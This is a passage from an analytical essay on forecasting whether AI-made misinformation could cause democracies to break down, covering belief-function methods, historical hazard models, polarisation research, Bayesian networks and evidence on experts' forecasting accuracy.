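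Ranges are easier to explain, and experts who have used the IDEA protocol already give lowest and highest plausible values. But ranges can be harder to use in decisions. The minister who needed a reduction of more than 2 percentage points to justify restricting political videos can act on an estimate of 3 points, but she gets no clear answer from a range of 0 to 5. According to Cuzzolin, many decision rules for ranges produce several acceptable options, and some of the rules that produce only one use only the best or worst case. Other methods search for policies that do tolerably well across the whole range.

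Cuzzolin's own solution converts each outcome's range back into a single probability by going the same fraction of the way up every range. This gives 42% for the first expert, compared with 10% from Lohn's formula, so the choice of conversion matters for ranges too.

Evidence also can't narrow a forecaster's range if she starts with the widest possible one. Suppose she allows every probability between 0% and 100%, then reads a study whose findings multiply the odds of a breakdown by five. A starting value of 0.001% rises to only about 0.005%, and the far smaller values she allowed stay even closer to 0%. Her range still runs from almost 0% to almost 100%. For evidence to narrow it, she would have had to exclude probabilities close to 0% or close to 100% at the start.

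### Paradoxes

Sentz and Ferson recount an objection to Dempster's rule by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. They agree only on the tumour, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the Belief in a tumour is 0.01% and the rest is ignorance.

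This paradox can't arise when the only question is whether a catastrophe will happen, because there is no third outcome for the experts to agree on. It could arise if an official asked why a democracy had broken down. One expert might be 99% sure that AI-made falsehoods were responsible, and another 99% sure that it was an economic crisis. If each gave the remaining 1% to a corrupt court, combining their views with Dempster's rule would give the court 100%.

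Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, argues that belief is the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim, which differs from the probability that the claim is true. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Paul will win $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter tosses a coin and says "ham" for heads and "turkey" for tails.

Paul has a 50% chance of winning. But he doesn't know what is in the sandwich, so neither heads nor tails would prove that he had won, and his Belief that he will win is zero. If Mary told him it was ham, his Belief would rise to 50%, because heads would then guarantee the money, and it would also rise to 50% if she told him it was turkey. Someone who made decisions based on Belief would therefore pay Mary for an answer that couldn't change his chances.

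Pearl also shows that Dempster's rule can fail to report ignorance, a serious fault in a method whose main attraction is that it reports it. Suppose one of three prisoners is guilty, and each is equally likely to be. The first asks the jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent, and the jailer names the second. We don't know how the jailer chooses when both are innocent, so the probability that the first prisoner is guilty could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives 1/2 for both Belief and Plausibility, as if the probability were known exactly.

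Lohn concedes that having many combination rules with strange and varied results is an important shortcoming, but replies that no technique suits every problem and that people who study AI risk have paid too little attention to how they handle conflicting evidence. He also quotes Pearl's view that Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Pearl adds that the available decision methods can't use this richness and are challenged by simpler ones. Pearl's criticism therefore damages the combination rules more than Lohn's two extra questions, which officials can ask without combining any evidence.

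### Whether a probability already includes ignorance

Bayesians, who work with subjective probabilities, doubt that anyone needs a separate number for ignorance. As Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out, every estimate of the probability of AI doom already describes the speaker's state of knowledge. A forecaster who is unsure about the rate of breakdown can assign a probability to each possible rate. The weighted average of those rates is her probability of a breakdown, and their spread shows how little she knows.

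Suppose two forecasters each put the chance of breakdown in a certain kind of democracy at 10%. One has seen 1 breakdown in 10 cases, and the other has seen 100 in 1,000. If the next democracy breaks down, the first forecaster's rate rises to 2 in 11, or 18%, and the second's to 101 in 1,001, or 10.1%. A Bayesian would show this difference by drawing a wide probability curve for the first forecaster and a narrow one for the second. Only the 10% matters for a single bet on the next democracy, but the width also matters to someone who could collect more evidence before betting.

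Lohn agrees that a distribution is better than a single number, but he objects that analysts usually have to assume its shape, such as a bell curve, without a good reason. He also objects that the weights of all the outcomes they have thought of must add up to 1. A Bayesian could reply that turning a triplet into a probability also requires an unsupported assumption about the missing evidence.

The Bayesians seem to have the better theoretical argument, but it doesn't help an official whose experts haven't supplied a distribution. In Saeri and colleagues' study, a specialist with years of data and one who was guessing could have divided their points among the levels of harm in the same way. Lohn's two questions would have helped tell them apart.

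### Training and scoring

Lohn accepts that triplets might be less accurate than probabilities, because almost nobody has practised with them, while forecasters have practised with probabilities for years and can compare them with what happened. But he says triplets might also be more accurate, if people find it easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true, as they may with witnesses in court. He hopes there will never be enough AI catastrophes to test this. His main aim, he says, is to help people think and communicate about risk, not to measure it more accurately.

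Researchers could run a partial test on democratic breakdowns by collecting experts' triplets for V-Dem's 87 democracies every year and comparing them with the outcomes. But to calculate a Brier score, they would have to convert each triplet into a probability. Under Lohn's formula, an expert who reports 90% ignorance would get the same score as one who reports none if their converted probabilities matched. The score would give the experts no incentive to report their ignorance honestly, and the researchers could not tell whether 90% was right.

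### When almost anything is plausible

Someone who knows nothing about aliens would have to give [0, 0, 1] for a landing next year, which makes it 100% plausible. The concerned group's hypothetical plausibility of 99.85% is also high because evidence against a catastrophe is lacking, and people may easily mistake it for a high probability.

Lohn writes that ignorance about AI may lead to "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action", and presents this as evidence that his method doesn't play down the risks. But ignorance makes the opposite outcome plausible too. For the expert with the invented triplet of [0.02, 0.18, 0.80], a breakdown caused by AI-made misinformation has a Plausibility of 82%, and the absence of one has 98%. A campaigner could quote the first figure and an AI company the second. If the minister knows just as little about the side effects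 of banning political videos, she would have to call those plausible as well.

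## The case for building the estimate from measured parts

The expert with the invented triplet said she lacked 80% of the information she needed, but she wouldn't be equally ignorant about every link in the misinformation scenario. Political scientists have two centuries of records on democratic breakdowns. They know less about how polarisation affects the risk of breakdown, and very little about what 20 years of easily produced falsehoods would do. People who favour building the estimate from parts would estimate each link separately, using historical records wherever they exist and asking experts only about the rest.

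Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have estimated the risk of a meltdown at reactors that have never had one. They estimate how often each pump and valve fails and work out which combinations of failures would melt the core. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a reason to treat AI catastrophes similarly. Evidence for one step in a pathway doesn't automatically support the next, so each step needs its own argument. In the misinformation scenario, the last step has the best records.

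### How often democracies break down

Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, estimated the yearly hazard of democratic breakdown for individual countries. He used survival models, which medical statisticians use to estimate how a patient's risk of dying depends on age and health. He counted a democracy as breaking down in the year its score fell below a dataset's threshold. The inputs include income per person, economic growth, years as a democracy, past breakdowns and how democratic neighbouring countries are. With V-Dem's definition of democracy, his results imply that doubling a country's income lowers the hazard by about 20%, while each past breakdown almost triples it.

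Treisman then calculated the hazard for a country with the characteristics of the United States. The ten-year figures below assume that the hazard stays constant:

| Definition of democracy | Yearly hazard | Ten-year probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy | 0.00002% | 0.0002% |
| Polity | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| V-Dem | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Freedom House ("free") | 0.6% | 5.8% |

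The Freedom House figure is the highest partly because a country can drop from "free" to "partly free" and still be a democracy by other standards. Treisman warns readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously, but thinks they show which comparisons make sense. In the Polity version, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to stop being a democracy than the United States in 2018. In *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), Treisman again described the probability of a US breakdown as extremely low.

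The average democracy is much more likely to break down. By V-Dem's definition, 40 democracies broke down between 2000 and 2018. The world had roughly 95 democracies in those years, so the average chance of breakdown was about 2% a year, or 18% over ten years.

In one test of his models, Treisman re-estimated them on data up to 2017. He then listed the 20 electoral democracies with the highest estimated risk of becoming autocracies and the 20 liberal democracies with the highest estimated risk of dropping to electoral democracy. Seven electoral democracies became autocracies in 2019 and 2020, and four of them were on the first list. Four liberal democracies dropped to electoral democracy, and all four were on the second. A machine-learning model with about 450 variables identified three in each group. Treisman's models therefore identify the most endangered democracies fairly well.

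A forecaster also needs to get the size of the danger right, and the second test is less encouraging about that. Treisman fitted simpler models, using only income and state capacity, to data up to 1999 and added up the hazards they gave for 2000 to 2018. With Polity's definition, the model predicted 22 breakdowns, and 22 happened. With V-Dem's, it predicted 19, and 40 happened. Adding growth and measures of each democracy's fragility raised the prediction to 46, but by then he knew how many breakdowns had happened. A hazard estimated with V-Dem's definition could therefore be wrong by a factor of two, even for an ordinary democracy.

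In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government, matched countries that became unstable between 1955 and 2003 with similar countries that stayed stable in the same years. Instability included civil wars and democratic reversals. Their model used only four inputs: regime type, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state-led discrimination. It distinguished the two groups two years in advance with over 80% accuracy.

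Most of a model's warnings can be wrong even if it classifies 80% of countries correctly. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 countries will become unstable within two years, and the model classifies 80% of both groups correctly. It will flag 16 of the 20, but also 196 of the 980 that will stay stable, so about one warning in 13 will be right. Goldstone and colleagues chose how many stable countries to include for comparison, so their results can be used to estimate how much one feature raises the odds of instability, but not how often instability occurs. A forecaster who wants a yearly hazard has to start from something like Treisman's estimates.

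### Wealth, age and the reference class

The US estimate is low mostly because the country is rich and has been a democracy for a long time. Treisman suggests that educated, well-connected citizens can watch their leaders closely and resist power grabs, and that democratic institutions grow stronger with practice. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* (Kaufman, 2025) describes another explanation, which is that rival groups in a rich society have more to gain by competing for a bigger share of the wealth than by risking a costly attempt to seize all of it.

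Leaving out foreign occupations, Treisman found no democracy that had failed with an income above about $26,000 per person or after more than 52 years. By 2018 the United States had an income of $55,000 per person and had been a democracy for 98 years by V-Dem's definition. This record is reassuring, but it also means his US estimate comes from extending a curve fitted to the failures of poorer and younger democracies. titotal's extrapolation from terrorist attacks had the same weakness.

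*Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, an unsigned blog post by Skeptonomics, uses a dataset in which democracies more than 50 years old had lasted a combined 1,076 years without a breakdown. It calculates that if the true risk of a breakdown were 0.34% a year, a run that long would happen by luck about one time in 40. The record therefore can't rule out a risk five times Treisman's V-Dem figure.

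The limit is higher still if the years aren't independent. One president usually governs for at least four years, and a recession affects many countries at once, so the 1,076 years, which come from only 25 countries, may contain far fewer separate tests. Skeptonomics settles on a range of 0.2% to 1% a year but admits it has no good way to choose within it. The post is a weak source for that range, though anyone can check its calculation of the 0.34% limit.

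Other critics doubt the old pattern will continue. Kaufman accepts that wealth protects democracies. He notes that Hungary, the richest backsliding country to become authoritarian, had an income of only $25,703 per person in 2024, against $89,678 in the United States. But nobody is sure why wealth protects democracies. If growth and welfare spending did so by giving most people a stake in the system, the protection may weaken as inequality rises.

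The choice of dataset can determine both how likely a democratic breakdown is and whether one has already happened. *Democracy in Decline* opens with an announcement from February 2025 that Polity had cut the US score from +8 to 0, well below the +6 that Treisman required for a democracy. By that standard, US democracy has already broken down, although the Polity version of his model gave this a chance of 1 in 2,500 a year. Either something very unlikely happened, or the model or Polity's raters were wrong. Treisman had objected to an earlier Polity downgrade, in 2020, as inconsistent with the project's own rules, and V-Dem still counts the country as an electoral democracy.

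### Democracies that are already declining

A forecaster could ask how often declining democracies fail, instead of how often rich, old ones do. Nord and colleagues count a country as in decline once small yearly falls in its score on V-Dem's 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy add up to more than 0.1. Of the 44 countries in decline in 2025, 28 were democracies when the decline began. Fifteen of those 28 have since become autocracies, including Georgia and Mexico. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than to survive.

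Their sample probably exaggerates the danger, because it includes only declines that are still under way. South Korea and Mauritius recovered and left the list, while Serbia is still on it although its democracy broke down in 2014. But eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only this year or last, and some may yet fail. In *Why Democracies Survive*, Brownlee and Miao (2022) studied the period from 1920 to 2019 and found that democracies that backslid survived more often than they broke down. Mounk (2022) replied in *The Danger is Real* that they had not seriously examined current trends.

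The United States' wealth and age suggest a ten-year risk below 1%, while its membership of the declining group might suggest one near 50%. Neither group closely matches the United States, since none of the 15 that failed was nearly as rich.

Treisman's model can use both facts because it includes the country's latest democracy score. His V-Dem results imply that a fall of 0.1 in the electoral democracy index multiplies the hazard by about 3.6. Nord and colleagues list the United States, the United Kingdom and Italy, which means each has fallen by at least that much. This adjustment raises the US estimate from 0.07% to about 0.26% a year, or 2.6% over ten years. The adjusted figure is not in Treisman's paper, and it depends on a pattern found mostly in weaker democracies also holding for strong ones.

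In *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, an interview with Gultasli, Treisman said nobody yet knows whether the United States faces an intense challenge that it will overcome or a long erosion. He advised people to reserve judgement.

### Whether polarisation makes breakdown more likely

Political scientists often name polarisation as a danger to democracy. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* lists it as one of four known threats, along with economic inequality, leaders who expand their own powers, and conflict over who belongs to the political community. Polarisation plausibly does harm because voters who fear the other party will forgive their own leaders for breaking the rules to keep it out of power.

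The task force's model gives some of the strongest statistical support. Goldstone and colleagues found that the most unstable regimes were partial democracies with "factionalism", in which polarised rival blocs compete and refuse to compromise. Their odds of instability were over 30 times those of full autocracies. In *What Happens When Democracies Become Perniciously Polarized?* (2022), McCoy and Press examined 52 episodes since 1950 in which democracies split into hostile camps. The country's democracy rating fell in half of them.

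These results don't show how much of the danger comes from polarisation itself. An economic crisis may both divide a country and weaken its democracy. Causation may also run the other way, since a leader who wants to take over the courts has a reason to convince his supporters that the opposition are traitors. Factionalism in a poor country with weak institutions may also have little in common with Danish voters disliking each other's parties.

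Researchers also lack a good historical measure of polarisation. McCoy and Press relied on V-Dem's expert ratings, which Treisman considered for his own model and rejected. He suspects that experts who know a country later collapsed into civil war will remember it as divided beforehand, which would create a correlation between polarisation and civil war even if there had been none. The ratings also hardly matched two survey-based measures of affective polarisation. Some were hard to believe. The United States in 2020 scored as more polarised than Rwanda in 1994, the year of the genocide, or Spain in 1935, the year before its civil war.

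Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight, but they can test only part of the link. In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not*, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood changed how warmly Americans felt towards the other party, for instance by telling them how generous one of its supporters had been to them in a game. People who came to like the other party more were no less willing to tolerate undemocratic behaviour by their own. This is evidence against the most obvious mechanism, that disliking the other party makes people tolerate such behaviour, although a brief change of mood may have different effects from 20 years of hostility.

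Public opinion may matter less in rich democracies than the scenario assumes. Treisman re-analysed a large study that had linked falling public support for democracy to later declines in the quality of democracy. He found the link in electoral democracies, but among liberal democracies the estimated effect was almost zero. This evidence bears only indirectly on polarisation, since two hostile camps can both believe they are defending democracy. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a change in public opinion must soon weaken institutions in rich democracies.

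For now, the cross-country evidence is consistent with polarisation having anything from no effect on the hazard to increasing it several-fold. A forecaster can include that whole range in an estimate, as long as she doesn't treat the strongest correlation as the size of the effect.

### Turning hazards into a ten-year probability

A hazard rate becomes a probability over ten years through a short formula:

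Ten-year probability = 1 − (1 − yearly hazard)¹⁰

With a hazard of 0.5% a year, a country has a 4.9% chance of breakdown within ten years. That probability rises to 5.8% if AI multiplies the hazard by 1.2, and to 14.0% if AI triples it. The probability attributable to AI is therefore between about 1 and 9 percentage points. All of that range comes from the multiplier, because the calculation treats the hazard as known.

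The 0.5% is only an illustration. Other starting points give the following results for a single country:

| Yearly hazard without AI | Ten-year probability | If AI multiplies it by 1.2 | If AI multiplies it by 3 | Attributable to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (Treisman's V-Dem estimate for the US) | 0.7% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 0.1 to 1.4 points |
| 0.26% (the same, adjusted for recent decline) | 2.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 0.5 to 5 points |
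| 0.5% (illustration) | 4.9% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 0.9 to 9.1 points |
| 2% (average democracy, 2000–2018) | 18.3% | 21.6% | 46.1% | 3.3 to 28 points |

The attributable probability varies almost tenfold within each row, depending on the multiplier, and about twentyfold between the top and bottom rows. A forecaster who picks the wrong reference class can therefore make as large a mistake as one who misjudges AI's effect.

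The historical hazards are useful as a rough estimate for a world without today's AI, because almost all the data come from before anyone could generate convincing articles and videos cheaply. They don't describe a world that also lacks recommendation algorithms.

The five-country question needs a hazard for each country. Suppose Canada and Denmark have Treisman's original US hazard of 0.07%, and Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States have the adjusted 0.26%. If the five risks are independent, the chance of at least one breakdown in ten years is about 9%. Applying a multiplier of 1.2 to each hazard would raise that chance to 10%, and a multiplier of 3 would raise it to 24%.

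These figures are placeholders more than forecasts. Italy's true hazard is probably higher than America's, because Italy is poorer and lost its democracy to Mussolini. The risks are also unlikely to be independent, since a deep recession or the collapse of an alliance could endanger all five countries at once. But each assumption is visible, so someone who thinks Italy's hazard is 0.5% can change that number without arguing about the rest.

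### A network of links

The multiplier is still a guess. A Bayesian network would replace it with smaller quantities that researchers can study separately. The network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table for each effect that gives its probability under every combination of its causes. In the misinformation scenario, one arrow might run from AI-made misinformation to polarisation, another from polarisation to breakdown, and two more from economic crisis to polarisation and to breakdown. Including those last two arrows keeps a forecaster from blaming polarisation for damage that a crisis caused.

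Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a 2% chance of breakdown in ten years if polarisation doesn't rise sharply, and 6% if it does. Without AI, there is a 30% chance of a sharp rise. The overall risk is then:

0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 2% = 3.2%

If AI raises the chance of a sharp rise in polarisation from 30% to 40%, the risk becomes 3.6%. The multiplier is only about 1.1, even though polarisation triples the danger. Even if AI made a sharp rise certain, the risk would be 6% and the multiplier 1.9. Someone who believes in a multiplier of 3 must think that polarisation is far more dangerous than this, or that AI also threatens democracy in some other way. This is probably the best argument for splitting the estimate up, because reasonable numbers for each link can rule out an overall estimate that had seemed reasonable.

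The network can also carry the forecaster's uncertainty. Suppose she isn't sure how strong either link is and gives each possibility a probability, shown in brackets. AI's contribution, in percentage points, would be:

| | Polarisation has no effect on breakdown (30%) | It triples the risk (50%) | It multiplies the risk by 5 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI has no effect on polarisation (50%)** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
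| **AI makes a sharp rise 10 points likelier (40%)** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **AI makes a sharp rise 30 points likelier (10%)** | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Her average estimate is 0.25 points, but she thinks there is a 65% chance that the true contribution is zero. The bottom row has only a 10% chance of being right, yet it accounts for more than two-fifths of the average. A study that ruled it out would lower her estimate to 0.16 points.

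*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* found the same lopsided pattern in estimates of an AI takeover. It surveyed 42 people about six steps that would all have to happen. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe, but after allowing for the uncertainty in each step, the essay concluded that the risk was more likely than not below 3%, since one low number is enough to make the whole product low. The essay therefore calls averages misleading, but an official deciding how much to spend still needs the average, because it includes the unlikely combinations where the danger is large. The spread is more useful for deciding what to investigate.

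SaferAI, a French research group, has built models of this kind for cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), its researchers divided nine types of attack into steps and estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. They had AI systems' scores on hacking tests but no data on how those scores relate to real attacks, so they used a Delphi study and simulated experts to estimate this. They then combined the estimates by running the model many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges.

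A model of the misinformation scenario could use experts in the same limited way. It would take the hazard from historical data and the effect of misinformation on polarisation from experiments and surveys, leaving experts to judge how far those results apply to the next ten years. The method is less promising here than for cyberattacks, because nobody has a reliable list of the steps by which a society stops being able to govern itself. A hacker has to complete certain steps in a roughly known order, and companies record the losses.

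### Feedback and tipping points

An ordinary Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't represent polarisation making people more willing to believe false stories while those stories increase polarisation. Modellers can avoid this by giving each year its own copy of the network, so that polarisation in 2027 affects belief in false stories in 2028. But they then need to know how strong the feedback is, which short studies can't measure accurately.

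Feedback is more troublesome still if it has a threshold. A small push might do almost nothing in most countries and cause a lasting change in one that was already close to the edge. In *Polarization and Tipping Points* (2021), Macy, Ma and colleagues built a formal model in which this happens. It represents a legislature or a similar small group whose members all influence one another:

1. Each simulated member belongs to one of two equal parties and starts with random positions on ten issues.
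2. Members move towards the positions of those they mostly agree with, and away from those they mostly disagree with.
3. The researchers vary how much disagreement members tolerate, and how much party loyalty counts compared with the issues.
4. They then add an outside shock, such as a pandemic, that gives both parties a common interest.

As tolerance falls, polarisation changes little at first and then jumps. Restoring the earlier level of tolerance doesn't necessarily undo the jump, because members who have moved far apart push each other away. Physicists call this hysteresis. In the model, a common threat can bring the parties back together, but beyond a certain point it may not.

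The model shows that simple, fairly plausible rules can produce a tipping point, but it doesn't show that any real country has one. Its rules concern positions on issues in a small group, while the misinformation scenario depends on dislike among millions of people who mostly never meet. The second rule is also doubtful. Takács, Flache and Mäs tested experimentally whether people move away from the opinions of those they dislike or disagree with, and found no such effect (*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, 2016).

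Historical data can't settle the matter either. Voting in the US Congress has become much more divided since the 1970s, which is consistent with both a tipping point and a steady process in which each party's moderates gradually retired. To detect hysteresis, researchers would need to see whether polarisation stayed high after the pressures eased.

A forecaster can still allow for a threshold. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that a country is close enough to one for AI to multiply its hazard by 10, and that otherwise AI has no effect. Her average multiplier is then:

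0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45

The calculation is easy, but neither the 5% nor the 10 comes from a measurement. If thresholds exist, the most important part of the estimate has the least data behind it, and building from measured parts only confines the guesswork to that part.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt even the historical hazards. It argues that economies, cultures and governments have served people's interests partly because they could not run without people. A government needs workers to pay taxes, soldiers to obey orders and officials to carry out its policies. All of them can refuse, which gives citizens power even between elections.

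If AI systems do more of this work, people lose that power without anyone having to seize it. A company replaces staff because its competitors have, and a ministry automates decisions because that is cheaper. The losses then reinforce each other. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and the companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and culture. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think humans could permanently lose control this way, even if no AI system tries to take over.

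Their argument covers much more than misinformation, but it directly affects the base rate. Treisman's low hazard for rich countries rests on a pattern from a time when wealth came mostly from people's work. Oil-dependent countries are a partial test of what happens when wealth comes from other sources, since their rulers have less need to negotiate with taxpayers. In Treisman's Freedom House data, democracies with more oil and gas income were more likely to fail, although he found no statistically significant effect with the other definitions.

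A single multiplier can't represent a process like this, because the hazard would keep rising. Suppose it starts at 0.07% a year and grows by a fifth every year, an invented rate. The chance of breakdown in the first ten years is 1.8%, compared with 0.7% if the hazard stayed constant. Over 30 years it is 58%, compared with 2%. A forecaster who answered the five-country question perfectly could miss most of the danger, because the question stops in 2036.

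*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* breaks the argument into a sequence of steps and identifies the weakest one. Handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself make people powerless, because they may keep the right to reverse the arrangement and institutions able to do it. The loss of power becomes permanent only if every realistic way to reverse it disappears, and that step needs separate evidence.

Some data bear on the usual reply that societies adapt. Treisman compared public support for democracy with its quality in countries that were liberal democracies in 2000. As quality declined after 2010, support rose. In four of the five countries with the largest declines (Poland, Hungary, Spain and the United States), the two moved in opposite directions, as they would if people valued democracy more when they saw it threatened. Nord and colleagues report that 10 of the 18 countries now becoming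 more democratic, including Brazil and Poland, are reversing an earlier decline.

But adaptation is often incomplete. Kaufman finds that few if any countries that recovered from backsliding regained their former quality of democracy. That looks a little like hysteresis, though it may only mean that courts and civil services are slow to rebuild. The recoveries also depended on voters, protesters and judges whom governments could not easily ignore. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect AI to weaken these groups' leverage, so past recoveries are better evidence against a collapse in the next few years than against one several decades away.

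## Can experts predict slow social change?

Someone who builds an estimate from measured parts still has to judge how polarisation will develop over the next decade. Hickman and others who favour asking experts think such judgements are worth having, while Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many of them are guesses. Researchers can test the judgements by comparing experts' forecasts with a simple baseline that takes no expertise, such as assuming that nothing will change. If the forecasts are no more accurate than the baseline, an official might as well use the baseline.

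Very few forecasting tests cover more than a few years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, explains that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score.

### Twelve months of polarisation

The test whose subject is closest to the misinformation scenario lasted only a year. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports a tournament in which social scientists predicted 12 measures of American society for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. The measures included life satisfaction, racial bias and political polarisation, which the organisers defined as the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' approval of the president in Gallup polls. Eighty-six teams entered, and all saw 39 months of past data first. Halfway through the year, the organisers ran a second tournament, in which 120 teams saw newer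 data and forecast the remaining six months.

The organisers compared the teams with three statistical rules. One predicted that each measure would stay around its historical average. Another started from the latest value and added random changes like those seen in the past. The third extended a straight line fitted to part of the past data. In the first tournament, 802 members of the public also made forecasts from the same data.

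Overall, the social scientists were no more accurate than the public, though they did better on four of the 12 measures. They beat all three statistical rules on only one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second.

Polarisation was one of the four measures on which the experts beat the public, although a second statistical analysis found too little evidence to be confident of the difference. They also beat the average of the three rules in the first tournament. In the second, they had six more months of data and a shorter period to forecast, but their errors were about twice as large as those of the straight line, which anyone can calculate in a spreadsheet.

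The pandemic made this an unusually hard year, and the organisers accept that social scientists might do better in calmer times. But the pattern of errors gives little reason to hope that experts will spot a tipping point. In the first tournament, forecasts for the first six months were less accurate than those for the last six. Many measures moved sharply when the pandemic began and later drifted back, while the forecasters had mostly predicted values close to the last ones they had seen. Their accuracy depended more on whether the measures stayed near their recent levels than on how far ahead they were forecasting.

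The approval gap is also an imperfect measure of affective polarisation. A new president took office in January 2021, so the gap could have changed without voters feeling any differently about each other.

The organisers suggest several reasons for the poor results. Social scientists mostly study individuals and small groups under controlled conditions, and the effects they find may be weaker outside the laboratory or may not add up to change across a whole country. Few social scientists have been trained to make predictions. PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023) reports that the same researchers found similar shortcomings when they tested psychologists' judgements of social change, though one of them said this did not make social science less important for policy.

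### Borders and bombs over 25 years

Forecasters have done better on questions about clearer events, even over much longer periods. In 1988 and 1997 Philip Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and carry out a test explosion. In 1997 he also asked whether particular borders would change or regions secede. Participants gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers after the last deadline had passed, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

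They used two baselines. One gave every case a 0% chance of change. The other gave every case the true base rate, which nobody could have known in 1997, so this baseline had an unfair advantage. The average Brier scores, where lower is better, were:

| Question | 0% for every case | True base rate for every case | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
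| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both groups beat both baselines on the nuclear questions at 10 and 25 years. On the border questions, they beat the true base rate by about a third at 5 and 10 years, but by only about an eighth at 25 years. These results are the best evidence that people can make useful forecasts of slow political change decades ahead. The forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, so they might have done better with more time.

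However, the study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea, of the countries on the list, became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also chose changes that were uncommon but not extremely rare, to give forecasters "a fighting chance". They warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from such limited evidence.

The baselines were also easy to beat in one respect, since neither distinguished Pakistan from Sweden. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the answers to four questions could reproduce most of the specialists' forecasts:

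- Does the country have an active weapons programme?
- Does it believe its existence is threatened?
- Could alliances or treaties reassure it?
- Could sanctions, military strikes or economic help persuade it to stop?

Treisman's models already estimate each democracy's risk of breakdown from its income, age and past breakdowns. An expert on democratic breakdown would therefore need to beat those models, which is much harder than beating a forecast that gives every democracy a 2% risk each year.

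The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk builds up over time. If a country has a 10% chance of a border change in five years, and the yearly risk stays constant, the chance is 19% over 10 years and 41% over 25. Most forecasters who gave 10% or more for the first five years gave lower long-term probabilities than this implies. An expert on a diffuse catastrophe could easily make the same mistake and give nearly the same probability of it happening by 2036 as by 2050.

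The answer scale was also too coarse for small probabilities. It rose in steps of 10 percentage points, so a forecaster who put the chance at 3% had to answer 0% or 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. The scale would be useless for the five-country question, where the realistic yearly risks are mostly below 1%.

### Pessimism about American democracy

Political scientists have made many forecasts of democratic decline, though usually over months or a few years. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Andrew Little scored forecasts from four surveys by Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors the state of US democracy. The surveys covered 69 events that would be bad for democracy, such as election disputes that led to more than 10 deaths, and an average of 254 experts forecast each event.

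The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% of them happened. In October 2024 the gap was even larger, at 44% against 11%. Little compares the experts with someone who says 50% every time, but a fairer baseline is someone who knows that roughly one event in five will happen. The score for that baseline is a calculation from Little's figures and does not appear in his analysis:

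| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0.25 |
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| 22% for every event | 0.17 |
| Median of all the experts | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, corrected for pessimism | 0.14 |
| Median of all the experts, corrected for pessimism | 0.10 |

The median expert forecast did about as well as giving every event a 22% chance, and the typical expert did worse. As in Tetlock's study, the baseline benefits from hindsight. But the experts were much better at ranking events by likelihood than at estimating their probabilities. Of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50%, only one happened. Of the 16 with a median forecast above 75%, 13 happened. The overall total implies that only about one of the 13 events in between happened.

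Little's correction uses this pattern, leaving very high probabilities almost unchanged and lowering those in the middle. For example, it changes the median forecast for the removal of the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, from 50% to 14%. The corrected score of 0.10 is impressive, but Little doesn't report testing the correction on events he hadn't used to create it. It may work less well under a different government, or on events that take ten years to unfold.

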